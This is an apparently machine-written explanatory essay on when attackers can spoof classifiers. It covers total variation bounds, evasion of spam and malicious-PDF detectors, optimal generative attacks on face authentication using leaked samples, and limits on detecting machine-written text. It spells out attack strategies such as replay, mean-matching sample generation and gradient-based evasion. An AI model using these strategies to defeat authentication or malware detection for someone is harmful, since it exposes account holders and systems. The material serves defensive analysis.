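# When an Attacker Can Spoof a Classifier: The Mathematical Conditions

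## What it means to spoof a classifier, and how feasibility is measured

A classifier is a rule, usually one that a computer has learned from examples, that assigns each input to a class. Many classifiers are used as safeguards, for example to unlock a phone for only one face, keep advertising out of an inbox, or block dangerous files. An attacker can gain by making such a classifier err in a particular way. A spoof is an input that the attacker makes so that the classifier accepts it as genuine, or as a member of a class it does not belong to. Statisticians, machine-learning researchers and cryptographers have all studied when this can work. Many of their results are thresholds, meaning that the attacker succeeds if and only if they have enough of a resource such as data about the genuine source, freedom to alter the input, or computing power.

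Most of these results are based on a statistical test between two hypotheses, "genuine" and "attacker", and on a single number that limits how well any such test can do.

### A face check

Suppose a bank lets customers log in by showing their face to a camera. The software compares the camera image with one stored at enrolment, computes a similarity score and accepts the person if the score clears a threshold. The customer is the genuine source. A spoof is an imitation of that source, such as a printed photograph or silicone mask of the customer's face held up to the camera. Engineers separately count a stranger who tries to log in with their own face as a "zero-effort" impostor, because the stranger has not imitated the customer.

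The software can go wrong in two ways. It may turn away the real customer, a false rejection, or let a spoof through, a false acceptance. Since light, angle and age change how a face looks, genuine images vary, and a stricter threshold reduces one error at the price of the other. (In work on spam and malware, where "positive" means malicious, a false acceptance goes by the name of false negative.)

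How often a biometric system accepts the wrong person depends heavily on whether that person is trying to fool it. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025), the US standards institute's rules for online login, require that a system match the wrong person at most once in 10,000 attempts by zero-effort impostors, who make no attempt to imitate anyone. For prepared spoofs, the guidelines set a target acceptance rate below 7%, a limit 700 times as high. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (Biggio, Fumera and Roli, 2014) explains why the two rates should be kept separate in general. Ordinary testing assumes that the inputs a classifier meets in use follow the same distribution as the data its designers collected, and an attacker deliberately breaks that assumption.

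### Total variation distance and its two bounds

Let G be the probability distribution of inputs from the genuine source, and A the distribution of the attacker's inputs. A classifier can be described by the set R of inputs it rejects. Its false rejection rate is G(R), the probability that it rejects a genuine input. Its catch rate is A(R), the probability that it rejects a spoof, so its false acceptance rate is 1 − A(R).

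Total variation distance, or TV, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same event:

TV(G, A) = the maximum, over all sets S of inputs, of |A(S) − G(S)|

It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they are perfectly separable, meaning that some set contains every spoof and no genuine input.

One bound follows at once. The rejection set R is itself one of the sets S, so A(R) − G(R) cannot exceed TV:

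catch rate ≤ false rejection rate + TV

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, use another form of the same inequality, in which the two error rates of any detector, at any threshold, add up to at least 1 − TV. If TV is 0.2 and the bank is willing to turn away 5% of its real customers, it will catch at most 25% of spoofs.

The inequality also works in reverse, giving a lower bound on TV from a system's error rates. Suppose a bank's face system rejects 5% of genuine customers and accepts 7% of masks. It catches 93% of masks, so its catch rate exceeds its false rejection rate by 0.88, and the camera images of masks and of real faces must be at least 0.88 apart in TV. If mask makers reduced that distance below 0.88, no software could maintain both error rates with the same camera, and the bank would need a sensor that records more information,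 for instance depth.

The other bound concerns accuracy. Suppose that half of all inputs are spoofs. The classifier is right when it accepts a genuine input or rejects a spoof, so

accuracy = ½(1 − G(R)) + ½A(R) = ½ + ½(A(R) − G(R))

The best rejection set makes the last difference as large as possible. It does so by containing exactly those inputs that the attacker produces with higher probability than the genuine source. Leaving one of them out, or putting any other input in, can only shrink the difference. With this choice the difference equals TV, and therefore

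best possible accuracy = ½ + TV/2

*Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026), an essay on detecting machine-written text, derives the same formula from the overlap between the two distributions. For each input, the ideal classifier picks the more likely source, so its probability of error is the probability of the less likely one. The smallest achievable error overall is therefore half the overlap. More training data or a better algorithm can bring a real classifier closer to this limit but cannot lower the limit itself.

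The ideal rule is the likelihood-ratio test, which computes A(x)/G(x) for the input x and rejects x if the ratio is too high. The Neyman–Pearson lemma of 1933 established that this test is optimal (Pensia, Jog and Loh, *The Sample Complexity of Simple Binary Hypothesis Testing*, 2024). When spoofs are rarer than genuine inputs, or one type of error matters more than the other, only the cut-off changes.

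### Two coins

For example, a genuine coin might land heads with probability 0.5 and a forged coin with probability 0.7. After one toss, the best rule is to call heads a forgery and tails genuine. This rule catches 70% of forgeries but also rejects 50% of genuine coins. The difference, 0.2, is the total variation (TV) distance between the coins. The rule's accuracy is 0.60, only slightly better than the 0.50 expected from guessing.

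The verifier can ask for more tosses of the same coin. With ten, the best rule is to reject at seven heads or more, which gives an accuracy of 0.74. With a hundred, the likelihood ratio passes 1 between 60 and 61 heads, so the verifier rejects at 61 or more. A genuine coin gives at least 61 heads about 1.8% of the time, and the forged coin gives fewer than 61 about 2.1% of the time, so accuracy is about 0.98 and TV about 0.96.

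For larger problems nobody wants to add up the probability of every outcome. Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues (2026), in *Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions*, give bounds that avoid it. For the coins the calculation needs only one quantity, which measures how much the outcomes of a single toss overlap:

ρ = √(0.5 × 0.7) + √(0.5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.979

After n tosses, TV lies between 1 − ρⁿ and √(1 − ρ²ⁿ). For a hundred tosses, these bounds are 0.88 and 0.99.

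For equal priors and a fixed accuracy, the number of samples the verifier needs grows in proportion to 1/(1 − ρ). If a forger improves the copy from 0.7 to 0.6, 1 − ρ falls from 0.021 to 0.005, and the verifier needs roughly four times as many tosses to reach the same accuracy.

Two pairs of coins can have the same TV on a single toss but differ in how easily repeated tosses tell them apart. Suppose a genuine coin never lands heads and a forgery does so with probability 0.2. The TV of one toss is again 0.2, but a single head proves the coin is forged, and after ten tosses TV rises to 0.89, compared with 0.48 for the original pair. A defender who can choose what to measure should therefore look for outputs the genuine source never produces. These calculations also assume that tosses are independent. A hundred video frames of one mask are far from independent, so they will help the bank less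 than the coin figures suggest.

### Rare attacks and attackers who adapt

Spoofs do not make up half of all log-ins, and the accuracy formula becomes misleading when they are rare. If one coin in a hundred is forged, a single head raises the odds of forgery only from 1:99 to 1.4:99. The most accurate rule after one toss is to accept every coin, which is right 99% of the time but catches no forgeries.

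Rarity can also make most of a good detector's alarms false. Schnell imagines a detector that flags 95% of AI-written essays and 5% of human ones. In a pile of 10,000 essays, 100 of them AI-written, it flags 95 AI-written essays and 495 human ones, so only about 16% of its alarms are right. The bound on the catch rate doesn't depend on the prior, so it is the more useful of the two bounds for security, where the attacker decides how often to attack.

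Both bounds take the attacker's distribution A as fixed and describe the best classifier for that A. Real attackers choose A after the defender has chosen the classifier. For example, a forger who knows the rule about 61 heads and may submit a written record instead of live tosses can write down fifty heads followed by fifty tails. The rule accepts this record every time, although the TV between it and a genuine coin's record is almost exactly 1, and any verifier who checked the order of the tosses would have caught it. A small TV therefore means that every classifier that seldom rejects genuine inputs will accept most spoofs, but a large TV means only that some classifier would stop them, and the bank may have installed a different one.

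### Describing the attacker

A theorem about spoofing must specify what the attacker can do. Biggio, Fumera and Roli describe an attacker by goal, knowledge and capability, and derive the attacker's best strategy from these. To find thresholds, it helps to split capability into access to the system and limits on what the attacker may submit.

How hard it is to spoof a classifier depends on the attacker's goal. Getting into a specific customer's account is harder than getting into any account. At a false match rate of 1 in 10,000, a stranger who tries their own face against 10,000 accounts should expect about one match without making a spoof. Some attackers need only one success, while others, such as spammers, need a high success rate over many inputs.

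An attacker's knowledge may concern the classifier or the genuine source. For knowledge of the classifier, NIST's (2025) taxonomy of attacks on machine learning separates white-box attackers, who know the system fully, including its training data and architecture, from black-box attackers, who know little or nothing about its inner workings but may be able to send it inputs. Each input an attacker submits to see the decision is a query. Gray-box attackers fall in between, for example because they know the architecture but not the learned parameters. Few real attackers have white-box knowledge, but analysts assume it to test a system against the worst case, since a defence that survives a white-box attacker also survives one who knows less and is otherwise no stronger.

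An attacker can often learn about the genuine source easily. NIST notes in its login guidelines that a face is not secret, because anyone can photograph it. In the crudest attack, the attacker replays a leaked sample.

Access covers where the attacker can insert an input and how often. An attacker might hold a mask up to a camera, or feed a digital image into the software behind it, which doesn't require making a physical object. The number of tries matters just as much as the point of entry. For systems with an adequate spoof detector, NIST allows ten failed attempts in a row before it requires a delay of at least 30 seconds between tries, and 100 before the system must switch the biometric off. If each attempt with a mask succeeded independently with probability 7%, the probability of at least one success in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.93¹⁰, or about 52%. Repeated tries with the same mask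 are not independent, so the true figure may be a good deal lower, but a 7% acceptance rate is still hard to interpret without knowing how many tries the attacker gets.

The last part of the description is the set of inputs the attacker may submit. This set is limited because a spam message still has to sell something and a malicious file still has to run its exploit. Theorists often express such a limit as a distortion budget, the largest change the attacker may make to an input under a stated measure of distance.

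### Existence, findability and cost

Saying that an attacker "can spoof" a classifier may mean that an acceptable spoof exists, that the attacker has a way to find one, or that finding and using it costs less than it brings in. A spoof can exist even when the attacker has no practical way to find it. For example, a password check accepts exactly one string, so a spoof exists, but if the password consists of 128 random bits, an attacker who can only guess needs about 2¹²⁷ tries on average, which is infeasible. Proving that spoofs exist therefore doesn't prove that the classifier is in danger, but it does rule out any defence that depends on there being none.

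*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004), an early paper to include the attacker's costs, treats spam filtering as a game between a classifier and an adversary. Each change to a message has a cost, and the adversary alters the message only if the total cost is less than the gain from getting it through. The classifier is naive Bayes, which adds up the evidence for spam word by word, so enough innocent words can outweigh the suspicious ones. Finding the lowest-cost disguise is NP-hard in general, which means that no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. The filter was still vulnerable in practice. After the researchers rounded the evidence scores to a grid, an approximate method found disguises in about half a second per message in the scenario where longer words cost more.

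On a collection with 481 spam messages, the filter missed 94 when the spammer did nothing and all 481 when the spammer could add up to twenty words to each message. When the spammer could only swap words for synonyms, it missed 408. Dalvi and colleagues built another filter to anticipate the added words. It missed 93, about as many as the original filter missed before the attack, and rejected no legitimate mail, but its design assumed exact knowledge of the spammer's costs and strategy. The analysis also assumed that the spammer knew the filter completely, which Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, called unrealistic when they set out to study what an attacker can learn through queries.

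Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, turned the search into a general method for classifiers that compute a smooth score. The attacker starts from a malicious input and repeatedly changes it in the direction that lowers the score fastest, while staying within a maximum distance of the original. They tested this on malicious-PDF detectors that count keywords, and let the attacker add keywords but not remove them, because removal tends to break the file. With the threshold set so that 0.5% of harmless files raised an alarm, adding five to ten keywords was almost always enough to get past a linear detector, which scores a file by a weighted sum of its keyword counts.

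Neural networks at first looked much safer in the same experiment. Their score was nearly flat around most of the malicious files, so the search had no direction to follow and stopped after a few steps. The researchers then added a term that pulled the search towards regions where legitimate files were common, and many more of the malicious files got past the same networks with the same limit on added keywords.

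## Attackers who imitate a genuine source from leaked samples

The attack on PDF detectors worked better once the search also favored regions where legitimate files were common. An attacker can go further by ignoring the classifier's weak spots and trying to produce what the genuine source would have produced. The attacker is then limited by how much data they have about the source. A thief with a thousand photographs of a bank customer can imitate that customer more easily than a thief with one, and for some kinds of source we can calculate exactly how much the extra samples help.

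### The authentication game

*Optimal Strategies Against Generative Attacks* (Mor, Peterfreund and colleagues, 2020) models the problem as a game. A source, such as one customer's face, produces independent samples from a distribution f_θ, where θ stands for whatever distinguishes this source from others. The defender sees k registered samples and fixes a rule for accepting or rejecting new ones. The attacker uses m leaked samples to produce n fake ones. The defender then receives n samples, which are equally likely to come from the genuine source or the attacker. The defender tries to maximize the accuracy of its decisions, while the attacker tries to minimize it.

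Both players know the family of possible sources and how common each one is, so the attacker knows what faces look like in general and lacks only the details of this particular face. Neither player sees the other's samples. The attacker moves after the defender fixes the rule. The attacker has unlimited computing power and can present samples that lie any distance from real ones (attackers with a distortion budget come later). Mor and colleagues argue that generative models are good enough that the only limit a defender can realistically assume is on what the impersonator knows.

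To state the equilibrium, write f(x|a) for the probability density of n genuine samples x, given that the registered samples are a. Write g(x|a) for the density of the attacker's n samples given the same a. The second density is an average: a is evidence about θ, θ determines which samples are likely to have leaked, and the attacker's strategy turns leaked samples into presented ones. By the equilibrium theorem, the best attacker picks the strategy that minimises

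the average over a of ∫ |f(x|a) − g(x|a)| dx

and the best defender accepts x exactly when f(x|a) > g(x|a). Neither can then gain by changing strategy alone. (If the two densities are equal on a set of inputs with positive probability, the defender may have to break those ties in a particular way, or at random, for this to hold. In the Gaussian case below, ties have probability zero.)

The integral is twice the total variation distance, so the defender's accuracy at equilibrium is

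½ + ½ × (the average over a of the TV between f(·|a) and g(·|a))

This is the accuracy formula for two fixed distributions, except that the attacker now chooses one of them. The defender's best reply is the likelihood-ratio test, so an attacker who expects it should make the total variation distance between the distributions as small as the leaked data allow.

### Replay

When the attacker has at least as many samples as the defender demands (n ≤ m), the best accuracy any defender can reach is exactly ½, which is no better than guessing.

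To prove it, let the attacker present the first n leaked samples unchanged. They are n independent draws from f_θ, and so are the samples that the genuine source would have presented. Once θ is fixed, the registered samples are independent of both. The pair (a, x) in front of the defender therefore has the same joint distribution in either case, whatever θ may be. If a rule accepts genuine presentations with probability p, it also accepts replays with probability p, and its accuracy is

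½p + ½(1 − p) = ½

The defender can always secure ½ by rejecting everything, so the value of the game is ½.

This argument holds for any k, so a defender with a million registered images, or even perfect knowledge of θ, does no better than guessing, however good the software is. But the proof relies on two assumptions, and a defender can target either. It assumes that the defender has never seen the leaked samples, since a simple search for duplicates would otherwise expose the replay. It also assumes that every presentation follows the same distribution f_θ, so an old sample is as good as a new one.

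### The Gaussian case

For n > m, the attacker has to invent samples. Mor and colleagues solved this case completely for Gaussian sources. Each sample is a list of d numbers that vary around the source's mean θ with covariance Σ. Both players know everything about the source except θ, and no value of θ is more likely than another beforehand.

The best attack is simple. The attacker draws n points W₁, …, Wₙ from a Gaussian centred on zero with covariance Σ, subtracts their average W̄, and adds the average ȳ of the leaked samples:

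Xᵢ = Wᵢ − W̄ + ȳ

The points the attacker presents scatter around their own mean exactly as genuine points would. In a Gaussian sample, this scatter is independent of the sample mean and carries no information about θ. The defender can therefore detect the attacker only through the mean, which the attacker has set to exactly ȳ.

The best defender computes the squared distance between the presented mean x̄ and the registered mean ā, scaling each direction by its natural variance, and accepts if the result is below a threshold α.

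These two strategies are best replies to each other. Suppose the defender uses a distance test with any threshold. The attacker does not know ā, but given the leaked samples, its likely values follow a bell-shaped distribution centred on ȳ. The attacker succeeds if ā falls inside a fixed ellipsoid centred on the presented mean x̄. Because the distribution is symmetric and single-peaked, the ellipsoid contains the most probability when it is centred on ȳ, so x̄ = ȳ is the best choice for every α. Conversely, if the attacker matches the leaked mean, the likelihood ratio depends on the data only through the distance between x̄ and ā, so a distance test is the defender's best reply.

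The accuracy then comes down to two variances. A genuine presented mean misses θ with variance 1/n (in units of Σ), and the registered mean misses it with variance 1/k. The errors are independent, so the difference between the two means has variance

v₀ = 1/n + 1/k

The attacker's mean is only as good as the leaked data, so under attack the difference has variance

v₁ = 1/m + 1/k

Since m < n, v₁ is the larger. Dividing the squared distance by the right variance gives a chi-squared variable with d degrees of freedom, the sum of the squares of d independent standard normal variables. With F for its cumulative distribution function, setting the likelihood ratio to 1 gives the threshold and the accuracy:

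α = d × v₀v₁ ln(v₁/v₀) / (v₁ − v₀)

accuracy = ½ + ½[F(α/v₀) − F(α/v₁)]

With one leaked sample, five presented samples and five registered samples in two dimensions, v₀ = 0.4, v₁ = 1.2 and α ≈ 1.32. Here F(t) = 1 − e^(−t/2), so the defender accepts 81% of genuine presentations and 42% of spoofs. The accuracy is 0.69, which is poor given that the attacker had only one sample.

Accuracy rises quickly with the dimension d. With the same m, n and k, it is 0.88 in ten dimensions and above 0.9999 in a hundred, because each coordinate provides a separate comparison between x̄ and ā. The expected squared distance between them is three times as large under attack for every d, but its relative spread is √(2/d), which falls from 100% in two dimensions to 14% in a hundred.

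An attacker might more naturally estimate the mean from the leaked samples and draw n fresh points around that estimate, but this works less well than replaying the samples. The average of the fresh points misses ȳ by a further random amount with variance 1/n, so the difference between the two means has variance 1/m + 1/n + 1/k, and the defender has a larger error to detect. In the two-dimensional example, the defender's accuracy rises from 0.69 to 0.72, but the increase can be much larger. If m, n and k are all five and d is 100, the defender's accuracy is 0.5, or chance, against replay and 0.92 against fresh points drawn around the estimated mean.

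The formula for the two variances also shows how the number of presented samples, n, and the number of registered samples, k, each affect the defender's accuracy. In two dimensions with one leaked sample and five presented, accuracy is 0.59 with one registered sample, 0.69 with five, and 0.77 with an unlimited number. With five registered samples and an unlimited number presented, accuracy rises only to 0.79. It approaches 1 only if n and k grow together. The defender does not need more data than the attacker, however. In a hundred dimensions, with ten leaked samples, twenty presented and only five registered, accuracy is still 0.74. The registered mean estimates θ only roughly, but its error affects genuine and forged presentations equally, and the forged ones scatter more widely around it.

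### Faces and handwritten characters

Images of real faces don't follow a Gaussian distribution, so Mor and colleagues trained two neural networks against each other, one as the authenticator and one as the attacker. They based the networks' structure on the solution for the Gaussian case. The authenticator summarizes each set of images and compares the summaries. The attacker summarizes the leaked images, generates random variations, shifts them so that their mean matches the summary, and decodes the result into images. The trained networks came very close to the theoretical accuracy on simulated Gaussian sources.

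The face images came from VoxCeleb2, a set of videos of people talking, with 5,994 people for training and 118 for testing. The other test used Omniglot, a set of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets. In both tests, one image had leaked, and the defender held five images and demanded five. The researchers compared their authenticator with ArcFace, then the leading method for face verification, and with a standard network for comparing characters. They tried three attacks: real images of a different source chosen at random, copies of the leaked image, and images from the trained attacker.

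| Authenticator | Data | Other source | Replay | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in the game | VoxCeleb2 | 0.897 | 0.837 | 0.822 |
| ArcFace | VoxCeleb2 | 0.998 | 0.598 | 0.526 |
| Trained in the game | Omniglot | 0.912 | 0.942 | 0.868 |
| Standard comparison network | Omniglot | 0.994 | 0.509 | 0.785 |

ArcFace almost never confused two people, but it was close to useless against deliberate imitation. If it used the same threshold throughout, its accuracy of 0.998 against strangers means that it hardly ever rejected a genuine person, and its accuracies against replays and learned spoofs imply that it accepted about 80% of the replays and 95% of the spoofs. Training a new authenticator against an attacker fixed much of this weakness, but that authenticator got one in ten decisions wrong against strangers, compared with one in five hundred for ArcFace. A bank would want to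 run both and accept only people who pass both.

In the replay column, the attacker has one leaked image and must present five, so it submits five copies of the same picture. This is not the undetectable replay of the theorem, because one line of code that rejects exact repeats would have caught all of them. ArcFace accepted so many because it measures how much faces resemble each other, not whether a set of images varies as a real set would.

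The learned attack is the more informative test. The authenticator's accuracy against it was 0.822, far below the near-certainty that the Gaussian formula gives in a hundred dimensions, although each image had 64 × 64 pixels. For the same m, n and k, the formula gives 0.82 in six dimensions. Perhaps faces, for this purpose, behave like a source with only a handful of unknown numbers, because a network trained on six thousand people can fill in most of a face from one picture. Or perhaps the trained authenticator fell well short of the best possible one. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right, but in either case a defender should not conclude from the pixel count that the classifier is safe. The generators also date from 2020, so the absolute figures are a poor guide to how present attackers would perform.

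### Stretching a leaked sample

In the Gaussian solution, when the number of dimensions d is large, the squared distance is close to d × v, with a relative spread of √(2/d). A defender can therefore tell v₁ from v₀ only if their ratio exceeds 1 by at least an amount on the order of 1/√d. If the defender knows the source perfectly, 1/k is zero and the ratio is n/m. The attacker then goes unnoticed as long as n − m, the number of samples they have to add, is small compared with m/√d.

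Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2019) reached the same threshold in *Sample Amplification* by asking when someone can turn m samples from an unknown source into a larger set of n that passes for genuine. They require the TV between the enlarged set and n genuine samples to be at most 1/3 for every source in the class. A defender who does not see the m original samples then cannot exceed an accuracy of 2/3, even with exact knowledge of the source's distribution and unlimited computing power.

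For d-dimensional Gaussians with unknown mean, an attacker can provably turn m leaked samples into m + Θ(m/√d) that pass as genuine, but no more, where Θ means "up to a constant factor". For arbitrary distributions on s values, the limit is m + Θ(m/√s). The attacker can therefore add a sample once it has about √d or √s samples, respectively, which is surprising because learning the source well enough to imitate it freely takes about d or s.

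For example, an attacker with ten leaked samples in a hundred dimensions can produce a set of eleven whose TV from eleven genuine samples is about 0.26. A defender who knows the source exactly can then tell the two sets apart with an accuracy of about 0.63. The attacker can do this despite having learned very little about the source. In a hundred dimensions, the average of ten samples typically lies about 3.2 standard deviations from the true mean, and a Gaussian centred there has a TV of about 0.89 from the genuine one.

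When the source has a finite number of possible values, the attacker needs to do little more than copy. Feldman, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Dependent Probability Estimation via Sample Amplification*, bound the simplest version of the attack, in which the attacker duplicates one randomly chosen leaked sample and shuffles the whole set. With m leaked samples and s possible values, the result is within √s/m of a genuine set in total variation distance. For 1,000 leaked samples and 10,000 values, this bound is 0.1, so the best classifier's accuracy is at most 0.55, even though the attacker has seen at most a tenth of the values.

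Copying works because genuine samples also contain matching pairs by chance. If the 10,000 values are equally likely, 1,000 genuine samples contain about 50 such pairs, give or take 7, so one extra pair doesn't stand out. Extra pairs start to become noticeable at around seven, which is close to m/√s, here 10. The shuffle also matters, because a defender who knew that the last sample was always a copy would check it first.

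Copying leaked samples can expose the attacker. Axelrod and colleagues describe a source with one common value and an endless supply of rare ones. It never repeats a rare value, so a duplicate of one exposes the attacker at once, and the right strategy is to add only copies of the common value. Continuous sources never repeat any value. For Gaussians, an attacker who keeps the original samples and mixes in new ones will fail unless m is at least of the order of d/log d. A rough calculation explains this bound. In a high-dimensional space, genuine samples deviate from θ in nearly perpendicular directions, while a new sample drawn around ȳ leans towards the average of the others. This lean is about d/m, against a chance variation of √(d/m). The defender must check every sample for it, so the lean stands out only if it exceeds the largest chance value among all of them, which is roughly √(2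 ln m) times the typical one. This happens when m is below about d/(2 ln d).

The attacker can get down to √d only by altering the original samples as well. The 2019 procedure shifts them to hide their relation to the new ones. In *On the Statistical Complexity of Sample Amplification*, Axelrod, Garg and colleagues (2022) gave a simpler method, which is to compute the mean of the leaked samples and draw an entirely new set conditioned on having exactly that mean. They proved that no other method has a smaller worst-case TV. Mor and colleagues found the same attack to be optimal in their game.

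### How much the defender's knowledge changes

All these results assume that the defender doesn't know which samples leaked. A defender who sees the m leaked samples can easily detect a replay. To fool this defender, the attacker's output must be close in distribution to fresh draws from the source given those particular samples, not just on average over the samples that might have leaked. An attacker who can do that can produce new samples at will, and so has learned the source's distribution. For Gaussians, the threshold rises from √d to d. The TV of 0.26 in the ten-sample example depended on averaging over possible leaks. Feldman and colleagues describe the same limit for statisticians, noting that a duplicated sample contains no new information and so passes for a new observation only in calculations that do not also use the original set.

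For some sources, it is hard to stretch leaked samples into a larger convincing set, even when the defender does not know what leaked. Bansal, Caro and Mahajan (2026) studied one such source in *Cloning is as Hard as Learning for Stabilizer States*, as a step towards a result in quantum theory. The source emits a random string of b bits, plus one bit indicating whether a fixed hidden subset of the positions contains an odd number of ones. Each sample therefore gives one linear equation about the hidden subset. With b genuine samples, the equations determine the subset with probability at least 0.28, and with b − 1 samples they never do. To turn b − 1 samples into b convincing ones, an attacker would have to produce an equation that the leaked samples do not imply. Bansal and colleagues use this to show that if an attacker starts with fewer than b samples, the TV between the attacker's b samples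 and b genuine ones is at least 0.14.

The contrast between the sources, up to constant factors, is as follows.

| Source | Smallest m at which one extra sample can pass | Smallest m that suffices to learn the source |
|---|---|---|
| Any distribution on s values | √s | s |
| Gaussian, unknown mean | √d | d |
| Gaussian, unknown mean and covariance | d | d² |
| Random b-bit strings with a hidden parity | b | b |

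Defenders in practice usually know less than the one in these theorems. Axelrod and colleagues asked in 2019 how much an attacker would gain if the defender had only samples of the source, or only limited computing power. For Gaussians the two variances answer the question about samples. With k registered samples,

v₁/v₀ − 1 = (n − m)/m × k/(n + k)

so the attacker can add about 1 + n/k times as many samples as they could against a defender who knows θ. If the defender registers as many samples as they demand, the attacker's allowance doubles. If they register a tenth as many, it grows elevenfold.

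A defender may also be limited to a fixed family of tests. *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026) replaces TV with a "fooling distance", the largest difference that any test in a given family can find between two distributions. The family's richness is measured by its VC dimension v, and about v/ε² samples are enough to estimate the acceptance probability of every test in the family at once, to within ε. When all possible tests count, checking that a source of b-bit strings is uniform takes about 2^(b/2) samples. The paper uses this result to test with fewer samples, but it also helps an attacker, who can keep redrawing at random from v/ε² leaked samples. A defender who applies tests from the family to one input at a time will accept these redrawn samples at nearly the genuine rate, even after seeing the leaked samples.

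Limited computing power is harder to analyse, and Bansal and colleagues list it as a direction for future work. *Cryptographic Conditions for Efficient Testing of Distributions and Quantum States* (2025) studies a related problem, in which a forger with an efficient sampler can make the presented samples depend on one another, as they do in a stretched set. A verifier can handle this with only a polynomial number of samples, but the paper's construction makes the verifier fast only on the assumption that one-way functions do not exist. Most cryptographers believe that such functions, which are easy to compute and hard to invert, do exist.

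### Samples that depend on each other

Every theorem so far assumes independent samples, but video frames depend on one another. Mor and colleagues named fake video and audio as the case they most wanted to treat next. Later work covers simpler sequences. *Markov processes for enhanced deepfake generation and detection* (Kouritzin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compares ways of telling fake sequences of coin flips from random ones. Students invented some of the fakes, each 200 flips long, and a computer generated the others. Modeling the sequence as a Markov chain with hidden states worked best for both detecting and making fakes, and people did worst at both. Kouritzin and colleagues see no obstacle to using the method on video, but they tested it only on coin flips.

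A theorem has been proved for one class of dependent data, the readings from a machine whose state at each step is a fixed linear function of its last state, plus a control signal, plus noise. An attacker listens for a time L to learn the linear function, then takes over and feeds the controller invented readings. Khojasteh, Khina and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, introduced this problem and bounded the attacker's probability of success. Rangi, Khojasteh and Franceschetti (2020), in *Learning-based attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, show that to deceive the controller for an expected time D, L must be of order D/log(1/ε), where a smaller ε means that the controller requires more certainty before it sounds the alarm.

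The squared error in what the attacker has learned falls roughly as 1/L. Each invented reading gives the controller a little evidence in proportion to that squared error, so after D steps the evidence is about D/L. The controller can decide once the evidence reaches log(1/ε). The recording must therefore lengthen in proportion to the forgery, just as n could not greatly exceed m in the Gaussian game.

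There is a further effect with no counterpart in the game. The evidence per step also grows with the size of the invented readings, and those have to respond to the controller's own signal. By sending stronger signals, the controller makes the attacker's errors larger and easier to see. (Attackers who replay recorded sensor readings belong with the monitoring systems discussed later.)

Nobody has proved a comparable result for faces on video, where frames depend on each other in far more complicated ways than a linear rule can describe. A simple example still shows how dependence weakens the defender's position. Suppose that all frames of one session share some of their deviation from the customer's average face, because the light and the angle are the same, and that any two frames have a correlation of 0.5. The mean of five frames then varies as much as the mean of about 1.7 independent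 images. Adding more frames never raises this effective n above 2, even if the system records 500 frames of one log-in.

### What a defender can do about leaks

The obvious defence is to demand more samples than could have leaked, and in high dimensions the margin need not be large. Suppose m = 100 samples of a 100-dimensional Gaussian source have leaked, and the defender asks for n = 150. The defender's accuracy is 0.74 with 100 registered samples and 0.90 with 1,000, and perfect knowledge of the source would raise it only to 0.92. Registering more samples therefore helps a lot up to several times n, but little beyond that. It is also convenient, since a customer registers once and logs in every day. However, registering more samples does not help when n ≤ m.

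This advice suits sources whose outputs rarely leak, such as the internal signals of a device. It fails for faces, because a customer with a public photo album may have leaked more images than any bank could demand at log-in. The defender then has to change the rules of authentication rather than the number of samples.

One defense is to find out which samples leaked. If a thief intercepted them during earlier log-ins, a defender who recorded every presentation has the same samples and can reject copies of them. The attacker must then learn the source well enough to produce new samples, which is harder. The record does not help against photographs taken elsewhere, and the genuine samples it contains could also leak.

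The defender can also make old samples useless by asking for something new each time. In a challenge-response check, the defender picks a random challenge, such as a number to read aloud or a sequence of head movements, and accepts only a sample that fits it. The proof that replay is undetectable no longer applies, because a leaked sample was a reply to an earlier challenge and does not have the distribution of a genuine reply to the present one. If there are N equally likely challenges, m leaked replies cover at most m of them, so a pure replay succeeds with probability at most m/N. With six-digit numbers and fifty recordings, this bound is one in 20,000.

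The bound covers only attackers who replay leaked recordings. Fifty recordings of six digits almost certainly contain every digit several times, so an attacker can cut them up and assemble any number, or train a voice model on them. In general, a challenge forces the attacker to generalise from leaked replies to a new one, so its strength depends on how much the leaked replies reveal about the new one. For a voice or a face, they may reveal nearly everything. The defender must then judge whether a generated sample seems real, as it would without a challenge, although the attacker has less time to prepare the sample.

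An attacker's chances can be calculated exactly for the hidden-parity source, with the b-bit string as the challenge and the last bit as the reply. An attacker with j independent leaked pairs can answer a new challenge with certainty only if it is a sum of leaked challenges, which happens with probability 2^(j−b). Otherwise the attacker can only guess, and is right half the time. With 128 bits and 100 leaks, the chance of knowing the answer is about one in 270 million, and the chance of guessing twenty answers in a row is about one in a million. After 128 independent leaks, however, the attacker can find the hidden subset with simple algebra and answer every challenge. For a challenge to stay useful no matter how many replies leak, the attacker must be unable to work out the rule behind them from examples, and designers get such rules from secret keys, not from faces or voices.

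## Passing machine-written text off as human

Language models have already learned from a large amount of published human writing, so an attacker who wants to pass machine-written text off as human does not need to collect samples. The attacker can use a model, or a program that rewrites a model's output. Here the genuine source is human writers, whose texts follow a distribution H, and the attacker's texts follow a distribution M. A false rejection means accusing a person of using a machine, and a false acceptance means taking a machine's text for a person's. The limits on both errors depend on the total variation distance (TV) between M and H.

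### The ROC bound

Most detectors give each text a score and flag it as machine-written if the score passes a threshold. The ROC curve plots the share of machine texts flagged against the share of human texts flagged for every possible threshold. The area under the curve summarizes the detector's performance as the probability that a random machine text scores higher than a random human text, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

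Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, proved that for every detector

area ≤ ½ + TV − TV²/2

The proof uses only the fact that the catch rate can't exceed 1 or the false-alarm rate plus TV. The curve therefore stays on or below a line that starts at height TV, rises at 45 degrees and goes flat at height 1. The line cuts off the top left corner of the unit square, a right triangle with two sides of length 1 − TV. The area under the line is 1 − (1 − TV)²/2, which is the same formula.

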